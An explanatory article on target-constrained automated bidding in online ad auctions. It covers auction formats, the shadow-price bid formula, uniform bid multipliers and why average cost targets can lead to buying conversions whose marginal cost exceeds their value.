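# Target-constrained automated bidding in online advertising auctions

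## What an advertiser tells an automated bidder, and what the platform does with it

In target-constrained automated bidding, software decides how much to offer for each chance to show an online ad. The advertiser gives the software a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible, and some limits, usually a daily budget and an average cost per sale. The software, which researchers call an autobidder, then bids in every auction the ad can enter. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes the autobidder's job as turning the goal and limits into a separate bid for each search, using predictions of how well the ad would do if it appeared.

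### One ad, from search to sale

Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, explains the auction using a search for "pizza delivery". The system collects every ad whose keywords (the search terms an advertiser has chosen) match the search closely enough, then removes ineligible ads, such as those that target another country. Each remaining ad gets a score called Ad Rank, which combines the advertiser's bid with the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the context of the search and several other factors. The system removes ads below a minimum score and shows the rest in order of score, so a good ad can appear above a poor one with a higher bid. The auction finishes just before the results page loads. Each search starts a new auction, and Google runs billions of them a day.

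Each showing of an ad is an impression. When a person follows the ad, that is a click, and on Google search the advertiser pays only for clicks. If the person then places an order on the pizzeria's website, the order is a conversion, the action the advertiser wants from the ad. A conversion counts only if the platform records it, so Google requires advertisers to set up conversion tracking before they use its conversion-based strategies.

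Suppose the pizzeria's ad gets 10,000 impressions in a day, 400 clicks at an average of 50 cents each, and 20 orders worth $30 each. The pizzeria has spent $200, which would use up a daily budget of $200. Its cost per acquisition (CPA), which is spend divided by conversions, is $10. Its return on ad spend (ROAS), which is the reported value of the conversions divided by spend, is $600 divided by $200, or 300%. The pizzeria can still lose money at this ROAS. If the ingredients and labour for those orders cost $450, its total costs are $650 and it loses $50 on the day.

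### What the winner pays

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of $3, $2 and $1 for a click, the winner pays $2. A bidder who cares about profit and has no budget limit can do no better than bid what the click is worth to them. Economists call an auction with this property truthful. If the click is worth $3, bidding $4 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $3 and $4, and the bidder then pays more than the click is worth. A bid of $2.50 makes a difference only when the best rival bid is between $2.50 and $3, in which case the bidder loses a click it would have profited from.

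The generalised second-price auction extends the rule to search pages with several ads by ranking the advertisers and charging each one just enough to stay above the next. In the example in Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs a rank of 40 to appear above the search results and 8 to appear below them. The first advertiser pays just enough to beat 50. The second pays just enough to meet the minimum of 40, because no advertiser ranked below it qualifies to appear above the results. Below the results, the advertiser with 30 pays just enough to beat 10, the one with 10 pays just enough to meet the minimum of 8, and the one with 5 does not appear. If Ad Rank were the bid multiplied by a quality score (the actual calculation is more complicated), an advertiser with a quality score of 20 would reach a rank of 80 by bidding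 $4 and would pay about $2.50.

This auction resembles the second-price auction but is not truthful, because an advertiser can sometimes earn more by bidding less than a click is worth. Suppose a click is worth $10 to an advertiser, the top place on a page brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, and rivals bid $8 and $2. Bidding $10 wins the top place at $8 a click, for a profit of $200. Bidding $5 wins the second place at $2 a click, for a profit of $640. Google's auction also departs from the textbook version. In 2019 Google began occasionally swapping the scores of the top two ads at random, and it tells advertisers that a wider lead in Ad Rank makes winning more likely but may also raise the price of the click.

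In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the $3 bidder pays $3. Anyone who bids the full value of a click gains nothing by winning it, so a sensible bidder guesses what the others will bid and bids slightly more. Aggarwal and colleagues report that Google moved its ad exchange, where websites sell space for display ads, to first-price auctions in 2019, and that Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020. An autobidder can bid optimally in a truthful auction by multiplying its estimate of each opportunity's value by a single number, but in a first-price auction the best bid is a more complicated function of value. Many of the cleanest results about autobidders assume a truthful auction, and the auctions on search pages are only roughly truthful.

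### The instructions

Platforms use different names for much the same set of instructions. The table gives those of Google and Meta.

| Instruction | What the advertiser states | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual bid | The most it will pay for a click | Manual CPC | (bid cap is the nearest) |
| Bid cap | The highest bid the software may place | Maximum bid limit | Bid cap |
| Cost target | An average cost per conversion | Target CPA | Cost cap |
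| Return target | An average return on spend | Target ROAS | Minimum ROAS |
| Volume strategy | A budget and nothing else | Maximize conversions, Maximize conversion value | Highest volume, Highest value |

According to *Value-based bidding* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer from the trade publication PPC Land, TikTok offers advertisers who care about the value of sales the same two options as Meta, Highest Value and Minimum ROAS, and Microsoft Advertising has equivalents.

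With a manual bid, the advertiser sets the most it will pay for a click, typically keyword by keyword, and that limit stays in place until somebody changes it. Advertisers can raise or lower the bid by device, place or time of day, but each adjustment is based on an average. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* describes a mortgage lender whose visitors on phones convert 20% less often than the rest, and who therefore bids 20% less on phones. This adjustment is correct on average but wrong in the mornings, when people look up loans on their phones before work. Google is promoting automated bidding with this example, but the arithmetic holds regardless.

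An advertiser who leaves bidding to software can still set a bid cap, which limits the software's bid in any one auction. Google allows bid caps only for portfolio strategies, in which several campaigns share one strategy. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* advises against them because a cap can stop the software from reaching the bid that best meets the target.

Target CPA instead applies to the average cost per conversion. An advertiser who sets a target of $10 is asking for as many conversions as the budget will buy at an average of $10 each, and Google warns that some will cost more and some less. Advertisers can also adjust the target by device, so a +40% adjustment for phones raises a $10 target to $14. Google says it will try to keep the cost per conversion equal to the target. Researchers usually treat the target as a ceiling, and Aggarwal and colleagues define the strategy as one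 whose average cost is "no more than a stated target". Under that definition, a campaign that averages $7 per conversion has met its $10 target, even though it has missed the equality Google aims for.

On either reading, the instruction does not reward saving money. Twenty-one orders at $10 each are better than twenty at $6 each, even though they cost $210 instead of $120. Economists call a bidder with this goal a value maximiser, as opposed to a profit maximiser, which would subtract what it paid from the value it got. According to the survey, the simpler goal is popular because maximising profit requires a monetary value for each conversion, which many advertisers find hard to give.

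Target ROAS is for advertisers who can estimate, at least roughly, what each conversion is worth. Rijo compares two clicks that each have a 2% chance of leading to a sale, with likely order values of $150 and $600. Target CPA would bid the same for both, while a target ROAS of 500% implies bids of $0.60 and $2.40. Meta's version is explicitly a minimum. Advertisers using its programming interface enter the minimum return multiplied by 10,000, so 15000 means a return of at least 1.5.

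A volume strategy has no target. The software tries to get as many conversions, or as much conversion value, as it can from the whole daily budget, with no constraint on the average cost.

Besides the goal and the limits, the advertiser tells the platform what to count. Google's software bids only for the actions the advertiser includes as conversions, so a pizzeria that includes newsletter sign-ups along with orders will get some of each. The advertiser also sets the value of each conversion. Since October 2026, Google has let advertisers in several campaign types multiply the value of a new customer's purchase by 1.1 to 5. Rijo notes that at 1.2, a first purchase of $100 counts as $120, which raises the reported ROAS without any more revenue.

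The platform combines these instructions with information about the person searching. Google's *About Smart Bidding* (Smart Bidding is Google's name for its conversion-based strategies) lists the signals that go into each bid, including device, city, hour, browser, language and whether the person has visited the advertiser's site before. The bid also depends on the wording of the search. A shoe shop that has chosen the keyword "boots" may enter auctions for both "leather boots" and "boot repairs", and the software can bid high for the first and low for the second, whereas a manual keyword bid would be the same for both.

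### From keyword bids to auction bids

Platforms at first sold search ads by keyword, and advertisers or their agencies set bids by hand or with simple rules. The earliest widely used automatic products took a daily budget and a list of keywords and tried to get the most clicks. *Explaining Smart Bidding* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's first tool for bidding towards a cost per conversion, Conversion Optimizer, became publicly known in September 2007 and broadly available in early 2008. Real-time auctions for single display impressions emerged in 2009. In 2010 Google introduced Enhanced CPC, which nudged manual bids up or down according to the chance of a conversion, and in 2013 it added Target ROAS. Google introduced the Smart Bidding name in July 2016 and emphasized computing a new bid for every auction, whereas earlier tools had recalculated bids periodically. Search Engine Roundtable's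 *Google AdWords New Machine Learning Based Smart Bidding* (2016) reported that Google compared the technology to that behind Google Photos and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Google added Maximize conversions in 2017, folded the two target strategies into the Maximize strategies in 2021, and restored their separate names in June 2026 without changing how they bid.

The best figure from a platform on how many advertisers use automated bidding is Google's statement that more than 80% of its advertisers do, based on internal data for four weeks in March and April 2021. This is a share of advertisers, not of spending, and it includes strategies with no cost target. More recent sources also describe automated bidding as widespread but give no figures. MediaPost (2025), a trade publication, says it became dominant by the early 2020s, and *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*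 (2026) calls it the prevalent way to manage campaigns. The share of advertisers using it on Google is probably at least as high now as in 2021. The share of spending that runs under a cost or return target would be more useful here, but it remains unclear.

### Who runs the bidder

Usually the company that runs the auction also runs the bidder. Advertisers once relied more on outside buying tools, known as demand-side platforms, to bid for space across many websites. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Meta and Google took over that role for ads on their own services, using automated bidding to do much of what the outside tools had done. Independent bidders still exist, and some advertisers use outside software to adjust targets and budgets while Google's software sets the individual bids. A tool that spans several platforms may also belong to one of them, as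 with Google's Search Ads 360, which manages campaigns on Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook, among others.

The platform bids for the advertiser, runs the auction in which it bids, records the conversions by which the advertiser judges the result, and keeps the payment or a share of it. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a value maximiser will generally spend until it reaches either its budget or its target, unless there is nothing more to buy. The advertiser's limits therefore largely determine the platform's revenue. None of this shows that a platform bids badly for its advertisers, and one that did so openly would lose them.

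According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), targets are popular partly because an advertiser can check them by comparing delivered results with the stated goal, whereas checking that software had maximised profit would mean working out what other bids would have achieved. The pizzeria can divide $200 by 20 orders and see that it got its $10 per order. It cannot see whether the same 20 orders were available for $150, and it usually has to rely on the platform's count of orders.

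The platform can also change the auction in which the bidder competes. Slides that the US Department of Justice used in its search monopoly case against Google quote Jerry Dischler of Google as saying that the company runs roughly a thousand experiments a year on the quality of search ads, of which about 20% relate to the auction in some way and only a fraction become permanent. The government wanted Google to disclose such changes, but Google's expert witness, Israel, doubted that disclosure would alter how advertisers bid, because they work out their bids by experimenting or by using the "smart bidder". The judge ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions publicly, in part to stop it from raising prices by adjusting them in secret (Mehta, 2025, *United States v. Google LLC*).

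## How a target and a budget become a bid

An advertiser's target and budget apply over a day or longer, but an autobidder needs a bid for each auction. A target average of $10 per conversion does not determine any single bid, because a bidder that has bought some conversions for $4 can afford others at $20. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) shows that in second-price auctions, a bidder can do almost as well as possible by multiplying the predicted value of each opportunity by the same number. The target and the budget affect the bids only through that number.

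### A day's conversions

Suppose the pizzeria's autobidder knew in advance every order it could win on a given day and what each would cost. The auctions are second-price, so each order costs the highest rival bid. When the autobidder ties with a rival, assume it can take as many of the tied orders as it likes.

| Price per order | Orders for sale | Total orders so far | Total cost so far | Average cost so far |
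| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 100 | 100 | $400 | $4.00 |
| $10 | 50 | 150 | $900 | $6.00 |
| $20 | 60 | 210 | $2,100 | $10.00 |
| $30 | 100 | 310 | $5,100 | $16.45 |

With a target of $10 and a budget too large to matter, the bidder should start with the cheapest orders. Each of the 100 orders at $4 costs $6 less than the target, which leaves $600 to spare. The 50 orders at $10 leave that amount unchanged. Each order at $20 uses $10 of it, so buying all 60 of them uses up the $600. The bidder gets 210 orders for $2,100, an average of exactly $10.

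With a budget of $600, the bidder spends $400 on the cheapest orders and the other $200 on 20 of the $10 orders. It gets 120 orders at an average of $5, half the target. At an average of $10, the same $600 would buy only 60 orders.

In both cases the bidder can get these results by bidding the same amount for every order. A bid of $25 wins everything priced at $20 or less and loses everything at $30, and a bid of $10 is right for the smaller budget. The bidder doesn't need to see the prices before it bids, since its bid loses whenever the price is higher.

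### Deriving the bid

Let v be the predicted value of an opportunity and p its price. Under a target CPA, v is the number of conversions the bidder expects from the opportunity, usually a small fraction. Under a target ROAS, v is the expected value of those conversions. B is the budget, and T is the most the advertiser will pay, on average, for a unit of value. For a target CPA of $10, T is $10. For a target ROAS of 300%, it is one third of a dollar of spending per dollar of value. The bidder's problem is to choose which opportunities to buy:

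Maximise the total value bought, subject to

total spend ≤ B

total spend ≤ T × total value bought

The usual way to solve such a problem is Lagrangian duality, which replaces each limit with a penalty for using it up, called the limit's shadow price. The budget's shadow price, αB, is how much more value the bidder could get with one more dollar to spend. The target's shadow price, αT, is how much more value it could get if total spend could exceed the target's limit by one dollar.

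With these charges in place, the bidder can judge each opportunity separately. Buying one adds v to the total value. It uses p dollars of the budget, at a charge of αB × p. It also raises the spending that the target allows by T × v while using p of it, and the difference is worth αT × (T × v − p). The purchase is therefore worthwhile if

v + αT × (T × v − p) − αB × p ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

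p ≤ v × (1 + T × αT) / (αT + αB)

The right-hand side is the most the bidder should pay. It does not contain the price, so the bidder can calculate it before the auction. In a second-price auction, a bidder that offers this amount wins when the price is lower and loses when it is higher, which is exactly what the inequality requires. The bid is therefore

**bid = v × (1 + T × αT) / (αT + αB)**

The shadow prices come from a companion problem, the dual. Each opportunity has a surplus, which is the left-hand side of the first inequality above, or zero if that is negative. Solving the dual means finding the charges that minimize the total surplus plus αB × B. This minimum equals the most value the bidder can get. In the example with a $600 budget, αB is 0.1 and αT is zero. Each $4 order has a surplus of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the 100 orders at that price contribute 60. The $10 orders contribute nothing,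 and the budget contributes 0.1 × 600 = 60. The total is 120, the number of orders the bidder bought.

Finding the exact shadow prices requires knowing the whole day's auction prices, so bidders estimate the shadow prices and correct the estimates as the day goes on. The derivation also treats rival bids as fixed, although rivals may be autobidders too.

### What the formula says in each case

A limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero because relaxing it would gain nothing. This simplifies the formula in most cases.

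If only the target binds, αB is zero and the bid is v × (T + 1/αT), which is always more than the target. In the example, one more dollar of allowed spending would buy a twentieth of a $30 order, because that order costs $20 more than the target. One dollar less would lose a tenth of a $20 order, which costs $10 more than the target. Any αT between 1/20 and 1/10 works, so the bid can be anywhere from $20 to $30.

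*Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reason not to bid below the target. The winner never pays more than its bid, so a bidder that offers $9 for every conversion will pay an average of $9 or less for each one. If it has budget left, it can raise its bids and win more conversions.

If only the budget binds, αT is zero and the bid is v/αB, which doesn't depend on the target. With $600 to spend, one more dollar would buy a tenth of a $10 order, so αB is 0.1 and the bid is $10. This equals the target only by coincidence. If the target were $6 or $60, the bid would still be $10 and the bidder would buy the same 120 orders. The target matters only if it is below $5, the average cost per order that the bidder already achieves.

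If neither limit binds, both shadow prices are zero and the formula divides by zero, so the bid has no upper limit and the bidder buys everything. In the example, this happens when the budget is above $5,100 and the target is above about $16.45, and any bid over $30 is enough to buy everything.

*A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, a bidder can calculate the best multiplier for the budget and the target separately, then use the lower one. Both limits bind at once only if the two multipliers are equal, which Balseiro and colleagues consider unlikely with real data. In the example with a $10 target, the budget determines the bid when it is below $2,100, and the target determines the bid when the budget is larger.

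### Which way round the target goes

Aggarwal and colleagues give the same formula in their survey, with τ in place of T, but they define τ in two ways. When they state the bidder's problem, τ is a minimum return, so value must be at least τ times spend. When they derive the bid, τ is the allowed cost, so spend can be at most τ times value. The bid formula is correct only with the second definition. The version published in *SIGecom Exchanges* in June 2024 has the same inconsistency.

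It has misled Vallaeys, who explains the formula to advertisers in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient* and defines τ as the required return, which for a target CPA is one divided by the target. A $10 target would then make τ equal to 0.1. If αT is 1/15, the formula gives a bid of $15.10 rather than $25, and the pizzeria loses all 60 of the orders at $20. The units don't match either, because 1/αT is in dollars per conversion and cannot be added to conversions per dollar.

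It is possible to write the formula with a minimum return R, but it looks different:

bid = v × (1 + β) / (R × β + αB)

Here β is the shadow price of the target when the limit is stated in units of value instead of dollars. Vallaeys, who co-founded the advertising software company Optmyzr, writes mainly about campaigns whose budgets run out first. The mistake doesn't change the bids in those campaigns, because αT is zero and τ drops out of the formula under either definition.

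### One multiplier for every auction

On search pages the bid is usually for a click, not a conversion. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, give the simplest practical version for a target CPA:

bid per click = κ × predicted conversion rate × target CPA

The multiplier κ contains everything that depends on the shadow prices. With a $10 target, a bid of $25 per order means κ is 2.5. The bid per click is then $1.25 for a search where 5% of the people who click will order a pizza, and $0.25 for a search where 1% will. One part of the system predicts the conversion rate, and a feedback loop sets κ. The auction uses its own prediction of whether the person will click.

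The bids of $0.60 and $2.40 that Rijo calculated for a target ROAS of 500% correspond to a κ of 1. In a second-price auction the best κ is usually higher. Deng and colleagues simulated markets of 100 advertisers and a million searches, with up to four ads on a page, and ran the simulation 100 times with different random settings. With one multiplier per advertiser, the average κ was 2.63 in the generalised second-price auction and 3.66 in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence and is truthful even on pages with several ads. The data were synthetic, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real markets, but they illustrate how far bids can rise above the target.

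Using the same multiplier in every auction is called uniform bidding, and it works when the auctions are truthful. Once shadow prices replace the limits, the bidder faces the same choice in each auction as a profit maximiser who values the opportunity at κ × T × v. In a truthful auction, that profit maximiser does best by bidding exactly this value, so the autobidder should too. The argument covers truthful auctions with several places on a page as well as the second-price auction.

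Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that their bidding formula has this guarantee if and only if the auction is truthful. The guarantee allows a small error because a bidder cannot buy half an impression to land exactly on a limit. With a budget and a target, the bidder may fall short of the best possible result by the value of up to four impressions, and may exceed each limit by up to four impressions. These errors hardly matter to a campaign that wins thousands of impressions a day. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that the error disappears if each search is a negligible part of the total.

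*PRO-Bid* (2026) points out that a single multiplier also requires the goal and the target to be based on the same quantity. Suppose the pizzeria wants to maximize sales revenue but states its limit as a cost per order. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the best bid in this case as the target plus a fixed fraction of the order's value, all multiplied by the chance of an order. With a $10 target and a fraction of one third, if an order were certain, the pizzeria would bid $20 for one worth $30 and $30 for one worth $60, so doubling the order's value raises the bid by only 50%. Adding a limit on the average cost per click has a similar effect, since it adds a constant to every bid.

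### Where one multiplier falls short

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a uniform bidder pays the same amount for every expected conversion it wins. That amount is above the target if κ is more than 1, and if κ is less than 1 the bidder could raise κ and win more. The best uniform multiplier for a bidder with a target and no budget is therefore 1, as *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) shows.

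The pizzeria would lose many orders this way. At a uniform bid of $10, it would win the 150 cheapest orders and pay $1,500, including $10 each for orders it could have won for $4. If it instead bid $4, $10 and $20 for the three cheapest groups, it would win 210 orders for $2,100, as in the second-price auction.

The single multiplier is still useful as a first step. Balseiro and colleagues note that a bidder can calculate κ × T × v as before and then work out what a profit maximiser with that value would bid. For the pizzeria, the first step gives $25 for every order, and the second lowers the bid to match the best rival bid. The second step is easy here only because the example assumes the bidder knows the rival bids. A real bidder has to estimate its chance of winning at each possible bid, as *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) explains for a bidder with only a budget.

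In the generalised second-price auction, the problem is instead that the second place on a page can be a much better deal than the first. Deng and colleagues (2021) give an example, adapted here to a $10 target. One page has two places for ads, which would bring the bidder 10 and 9 conversions. A rival bids $90 for the top place, and nobody else wants the second. Another page has a single place that would bring 8 conversions, and a rival bids $100 for it.

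A uniform bidder has to offer at least $12.50 per conversion to win the second page. That bid also wins it the top place on the first page, for $90. It would pay $190 in total for 18 conversions, or about $10.56 each, which is over the target, so it has to give up the second page and gets at most 10 conversions. A bidder that can vary its multiplier bids close to zero on the first page, takes the second place there for free, and pays $100 for the second page. It gets 17 conversions at an average of $5.88 each.

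In a VCG auction, the uniform bidder would have no difficulty. The top place on the first page would cost it only $9, the amount the rival loses by moving down to second place. It would get 18 conversions for $109.

It is less clear how much advertisers lose by bidding uniformly on real search pages. Deng and colleagues (2021) suggest that varying the multiplier may not be worth the complexity in generalised second-price auctions, but may be in first-price auctions, where the gains are larger. Consistent with this, when bidders in their 2023 simulations could use different multipliers for different groups of searches, they varied them most in first-price auctions, less in generalised second-price auctions and not at all in VCG auctions. However, every bidder in those simulations gained the option at the same time, so the results don't show how much one advertiser would gain from using it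 alone.

### Bidders that count the money they save

Suppose each order is worth $15 to an advertiser before the cost of advertising. With no limits, a profit maximiser bids $15 per order in the second-price auction and buys the 150 cheapest orders for $900, for a profit of $1,350. A value maximiser with a target of $10 per order buys 210 orders for $2,100, for a profit of $1,050. The value maximiser meets its target but pays more for the last 60 orders than they are worth.

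A profit maximiser can have a target too. If each conversion is worth W dollars, the formula that Li and colleagues give for this case amounts to a bid per conversion of

(W + αT × T) / (1 + αT)

This is a weighted average of W and the target, so if the target is below W, the bid never exceeds the conversion's value. (A profit maximiser's shadow prices are in dollars of profit per dollar.) The value maximiser's bid of T + 1/αT can exceed that value. In the example, it is between $20 and $30 whether an order is worth $15 or $50.

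The profit maximiser and the value maximiser bid the same when the budget binds for both. The survey gives the profit maximiser's bid with a budget and no target as W/(1 + αB), where αB is the profit from the last dollar of budget. Suppose an order is worth $30, the budget is $600, and the last order it buys costs $10. The last dollar then buys a tenth of an order, which is worth $3 and adds $2 of profit. So αB is 2 and the bid is $30/3, or $10, the same as the value maximiser's. Both bidders get the same 120 orders. Because both spend the full $600, whatever brings the most value also brings the most profit.

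According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, many advertisers fix a budget first and then try to get as much as they can for it. These advertisers lose nothing by using a value maximiser as long as the last conversion they buy is worth more than it costs.

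## Why a campaign on target can buy very expensive conversions

A limit on the average cost of conversions does not limit the cost of any one of them. The pizzeria's 210 orders cost exactly $10 on average, but the savings on the first 100 offset the extra cost of 60 that cost $20 each.

Suppose each order is worth $12 to the pizzeria before the cost of advertising. The 210 orders cost $2,100 and are worth $2,520, so the pizzeria makes $420. If the bidder had stopped after the second price tier, the pizzeria would have paid $900 for 150 orders worth $1,800 and made $900. The last 60 orders cost $1,200 and were worth $720, a loss of $8 on each. The pizzeria's campaign report shows only 210 orders at an average of $10, which looks like a $2 profit on every order.

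Marginal cost is the cost of the last conversions a bidder buys. Here it is $20, twice the average. The pizzeria's bidder had every price in advance and still paid $20 for some orders, because that was how to get the most orders at an average of $10. The factors to which Google attributes costs above the target also matter. These are changes in advertisers' websites or ads, stronger competition, and conversion rates that differ from Google's predictions.

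### Evenly spread prices

How far the bid rises above the target depends on how many cheap conversions there are. Take a second-price auction in which prices run evenly up from zero, with 10 orders for sale in each one-dollar range. A bid of b dollars wins 10 × b orders at prices from zero to b, so their average cost is b/2. The bidder raises its bid until this average reaches the target T:

b/2 = T, so **b = 2T**

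With a $10 target, the bidder bids $20 and gets 200 orders for $2,000. Half of them cost more than the target. If an order is worth $12, the profit is $400. A bid of $12 would have bought 120 orders at an average of $6, for a profit of $720.

Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, give the general rule. Let H(p) be the number of conversions available at a price of p or less. If there is no minimum price, the bid b solves

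H(b) × (b − T) = ∫₀ᵇ H(z) dz

The right-hand side is the difference between the bid and the price, summed over every conversion the bidder wins. The left-hand side is the total needed for the average cost to equal T. When prices are evenly spread, H(z) is proportional to z and the bid is twice the target. If H(z) is proportional to z², most of the supply is expensive and the bid is only 1.5 times the target. If H(z) is proportional to the square root of z, cheap conversions are plentiful and the bid is three times the target.

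A minimum price, or reserve price, lowers the bid because the bidder saves less on the cheapest conversions. With evenly spread prices and a reserve price of r, the bid is T + √(T² − r²), so a reserve price of $6 lowers the pizzeria's bid from $20 to $18.

Return targets work the same way, since Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* also describes the target as an average. Suppose a shop has a target ROAS of 500% and keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs. On average, a dollar of advertising brings in $5 of sales and $1.50 of margin. If prices are evenly spread, the last dollar of advertising brings in only $2.50 of sales and 75 cents of margin, so the shop loses 25 cents on it.

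### When every conversion costs the same

In a first-price auction, a uniform bidder with budget to spare bids its target every time, so no conversion is expected to cost more than the target. The last conversions can still be poor value, because the bidder has to raise its bid in every auction to win them, including auctions it was already winning.

At a bid of $4, the pizzeria wins 100 orders for $400. At $10, it wins 150 orders for $1,500. The extra 50 orders add $1,100 to the bill, or $22 each, even though the pizzeria pays $10 for every order. If an order is worth $12, raising the bid cuts the profit from $800 to $300.

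Something similar can happen on search pages, where a higher bid may move an ad up the page and make all its clicks more expensive. Mozilla tried three levels of bidding on its top keywords in three separate weeks and published simplified figures based on the results. Moving from the lowest spending level to the middle one brought 8,500 more clicks for an extra $1,500, or about $0.18 each. Moving from the middle to the highest brought another 1,500 clicks for an extra $1,000, or about $0.67 each.

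The average cost per click rose only from $0.09 to $0.10 in that last step, still well below the $0.20 that Mozilla supposed a click was worth. Most of the extra $1,000 went to the 98,500 clicks it was already getting, which now cost about a penny more each. Mozilla acknowledged that the three weeks may have differed in other ways and that it had mostly looked at clicks instead of downloads.

### Choosing a target from the value of a conversion

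Mehta and Perlroth, researchers at Google, compare two instructions an advertiser could give, a marginal-CPA bid and a target CPA. With a marginal-CPA bid, the advertiser states the most it will pay for any one conversion, and the software bids that amount every time. In a second-price auction, a pizzeria that values an order at $12 maximizes its profit with a marginal-CPA bid of $12.

Mehta and Perlroth show that the pizzeria can get the same result from a target CPA, provided the platform keeps to its announced rules. To make the software bid $12, the pizzeria has to set the target to the average cost of all the orders priced below $12. In the four-tier example, those are the first 150 orders, which average $6. The right target is also $6 when prices are evenly spread, because the average is then half of $12. An advertiser who sets the target equal to the value of a conversion makes no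 profit if the software reaches it, however prices are distributed.

The right target changes when prices do. Suppose stronger competition raises the price of the cheapest 100 orders from $4 to $7. The pizzeria should still buy the same 150 orders, which now cost $8 on average. If it leaves its target at $6, it buys nothing, because no order costs $6 or less. If the price of the cheapest orders instead falls to $2, the $6 target leaves $200 to spare, and the software spends it on about 14 orders at $20. A bid of $12 would have been right in all three cases. (A bid cap can add this kind of limit to a target.)

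To set the right target, the pizzeria therefore needs to know the prices as well as the value of an order. It can't rely on Google's suggested target instead. For a campaign with a history of conversions, Google recommends the average CPA of the last 30 days, adjusted for conversions that arrive late. A pizzeria that has been averaging $10 would get a recommendation of about $10 whether an order is worth $12 or $25.

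Even so, Mehta and Perlroth argue that a profit maximiser should prefer a target if it doesn't trust the platform to keep to its rules. Suppose prices are evenly spread and the pizzeria bids $12. A platform that sees the bid could raise the reserve price to $12 and take all the profit. If the pizzeria expects this, its best bid is $6, which gets it 60 orders for $360 and leaves a profit of $360.

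If the pizzeria sets a target of $6 per order, the platform collects an average of $6 per order whatever the reserve price, so it earns more only when the pizzeria gets more orders. The platform therefore does best with no reserve price. The pizzeria then gets 120 orders for $720 and makes $720, and the platform's revenue doubles too.

This is a good argument for a target of $6, but not for a target of $10. The model also assumes that the advertiser and the platform interact only once. In practice, as Mehta and Perlroth point out, advertisers can run experiments and platforms can submit to outside audits, which makes it harder to change the rules in secret.

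### How quickly returns diminish in practice

These examples assume that extra conversions get more expensive as spending rises. *R&F-Inventory* (2026), which introduces a dataset on advertising reach, reports that researchers commonly make this assumption and that earlier public datasets did not show how results change with the budget. Most available figures therefore come from platforms' own simulations and a few experiments.

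Google launched its first Bid Simulator in August 2009. Varian (2009), then Google's chief economist, advised advertisers to raise their bids when the simulator showed that each extra click would cost less than a click was worth, and to lower them when it would cost more. The current simulators for target CPA and target ROAS apply different targets to the auctions a campaign entered in the last seven days, and Google adjusts the results for expected seasonal changes. According to Google's *Estimate your results with bid, budget, and target simulators*, estimates may be unavailable if a campaign has few clicks or has come close to its daily budget in the past week.

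Marvin's *Google AdWords Adds Bidding Tools For Target CPA And Target ROAS* describes an example from the 2015 launch of the target CPA simulator. Raising the target from $9.00 to $11.30 would bring 175 more conversions for nearly $3,700, or about $21 each. If the campaign met both targets exactly, its spending would rise by about 55% and its conversions by about 23%. The simple model with evenly spread prices gives a similar cost of $20.30 per extra conversion. But this is one estimate for one campaign, and the simulator replays past auctions, so it cannot show how rivals would respond.

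Grenfell, who writes for advertisers, gives a simulator example in which raising the target to $20 means paying $40 for each extra conversion. The advertiser has a margin of $25 per conversion, so it would lose $15 on each extra one, even though the new average cost is below the margin.

Large advertisers also use marginal returns to divide their spending. PPC Hero's *What I learned managing a $100M+ Paid Ads Budget at eBay* describes a team that adjusted bids to balance the return on the last dollar across every segment it could think of. *Power More Conversions and Value through Cross-Channel Bid Optimization*, a Google help page, also warns that a segment's average return can mislead. This advice helps an advertiser divide its spending well, but not decide when to stop spending. The pizzeria's bidder already applies the same $20 limit to every order and still buys 60 orders too many.

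Results from field experiments are less consistent. MediaPost's *A Call For Search Experiments To Become Status Quo* describes a search campaign in which spending rose by 164% and clicks by 166%, so the extra clicks cost no more than the earlier ones. These figures don't show whether the extra clicks were as likely to lead to sales.

Hermle and Martini (2022), in *Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split*, ran a larger experiment on LinkedIn's job ads. LinkedIn randomly divided its users into two equal groups. It then made two copies of each ad, one with 60% of the ad's budget and one with 40%, and randomly chose which group saw which copy. The difference in applicants between the copies measured the effect of the extra spending. Comparing different ads with large and small budgets would have been misleading, because employers may spend more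 on ads they expect to do well.

An extra dollar brought fewer applicants in richer countries and for more senior jobs, where employers pay more to compete for candidates. LinkedIn kept the numbers confidential. In a separate test, Hermle and Martini compared ads with 60/40 and 50/50 splits and found no significant difference in total performance. If returns diminished very sharply, the uneven split should have done worse.

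However, that test is weak evidence against diminishing returns. When prices are evenly spread, conversions grow with the square root of spending, and the marginal conversion costs twice the average. Even then, moving from a 50/50 to a 60/40 split would lose only about 0.5% of conversions, which is easy to miss.

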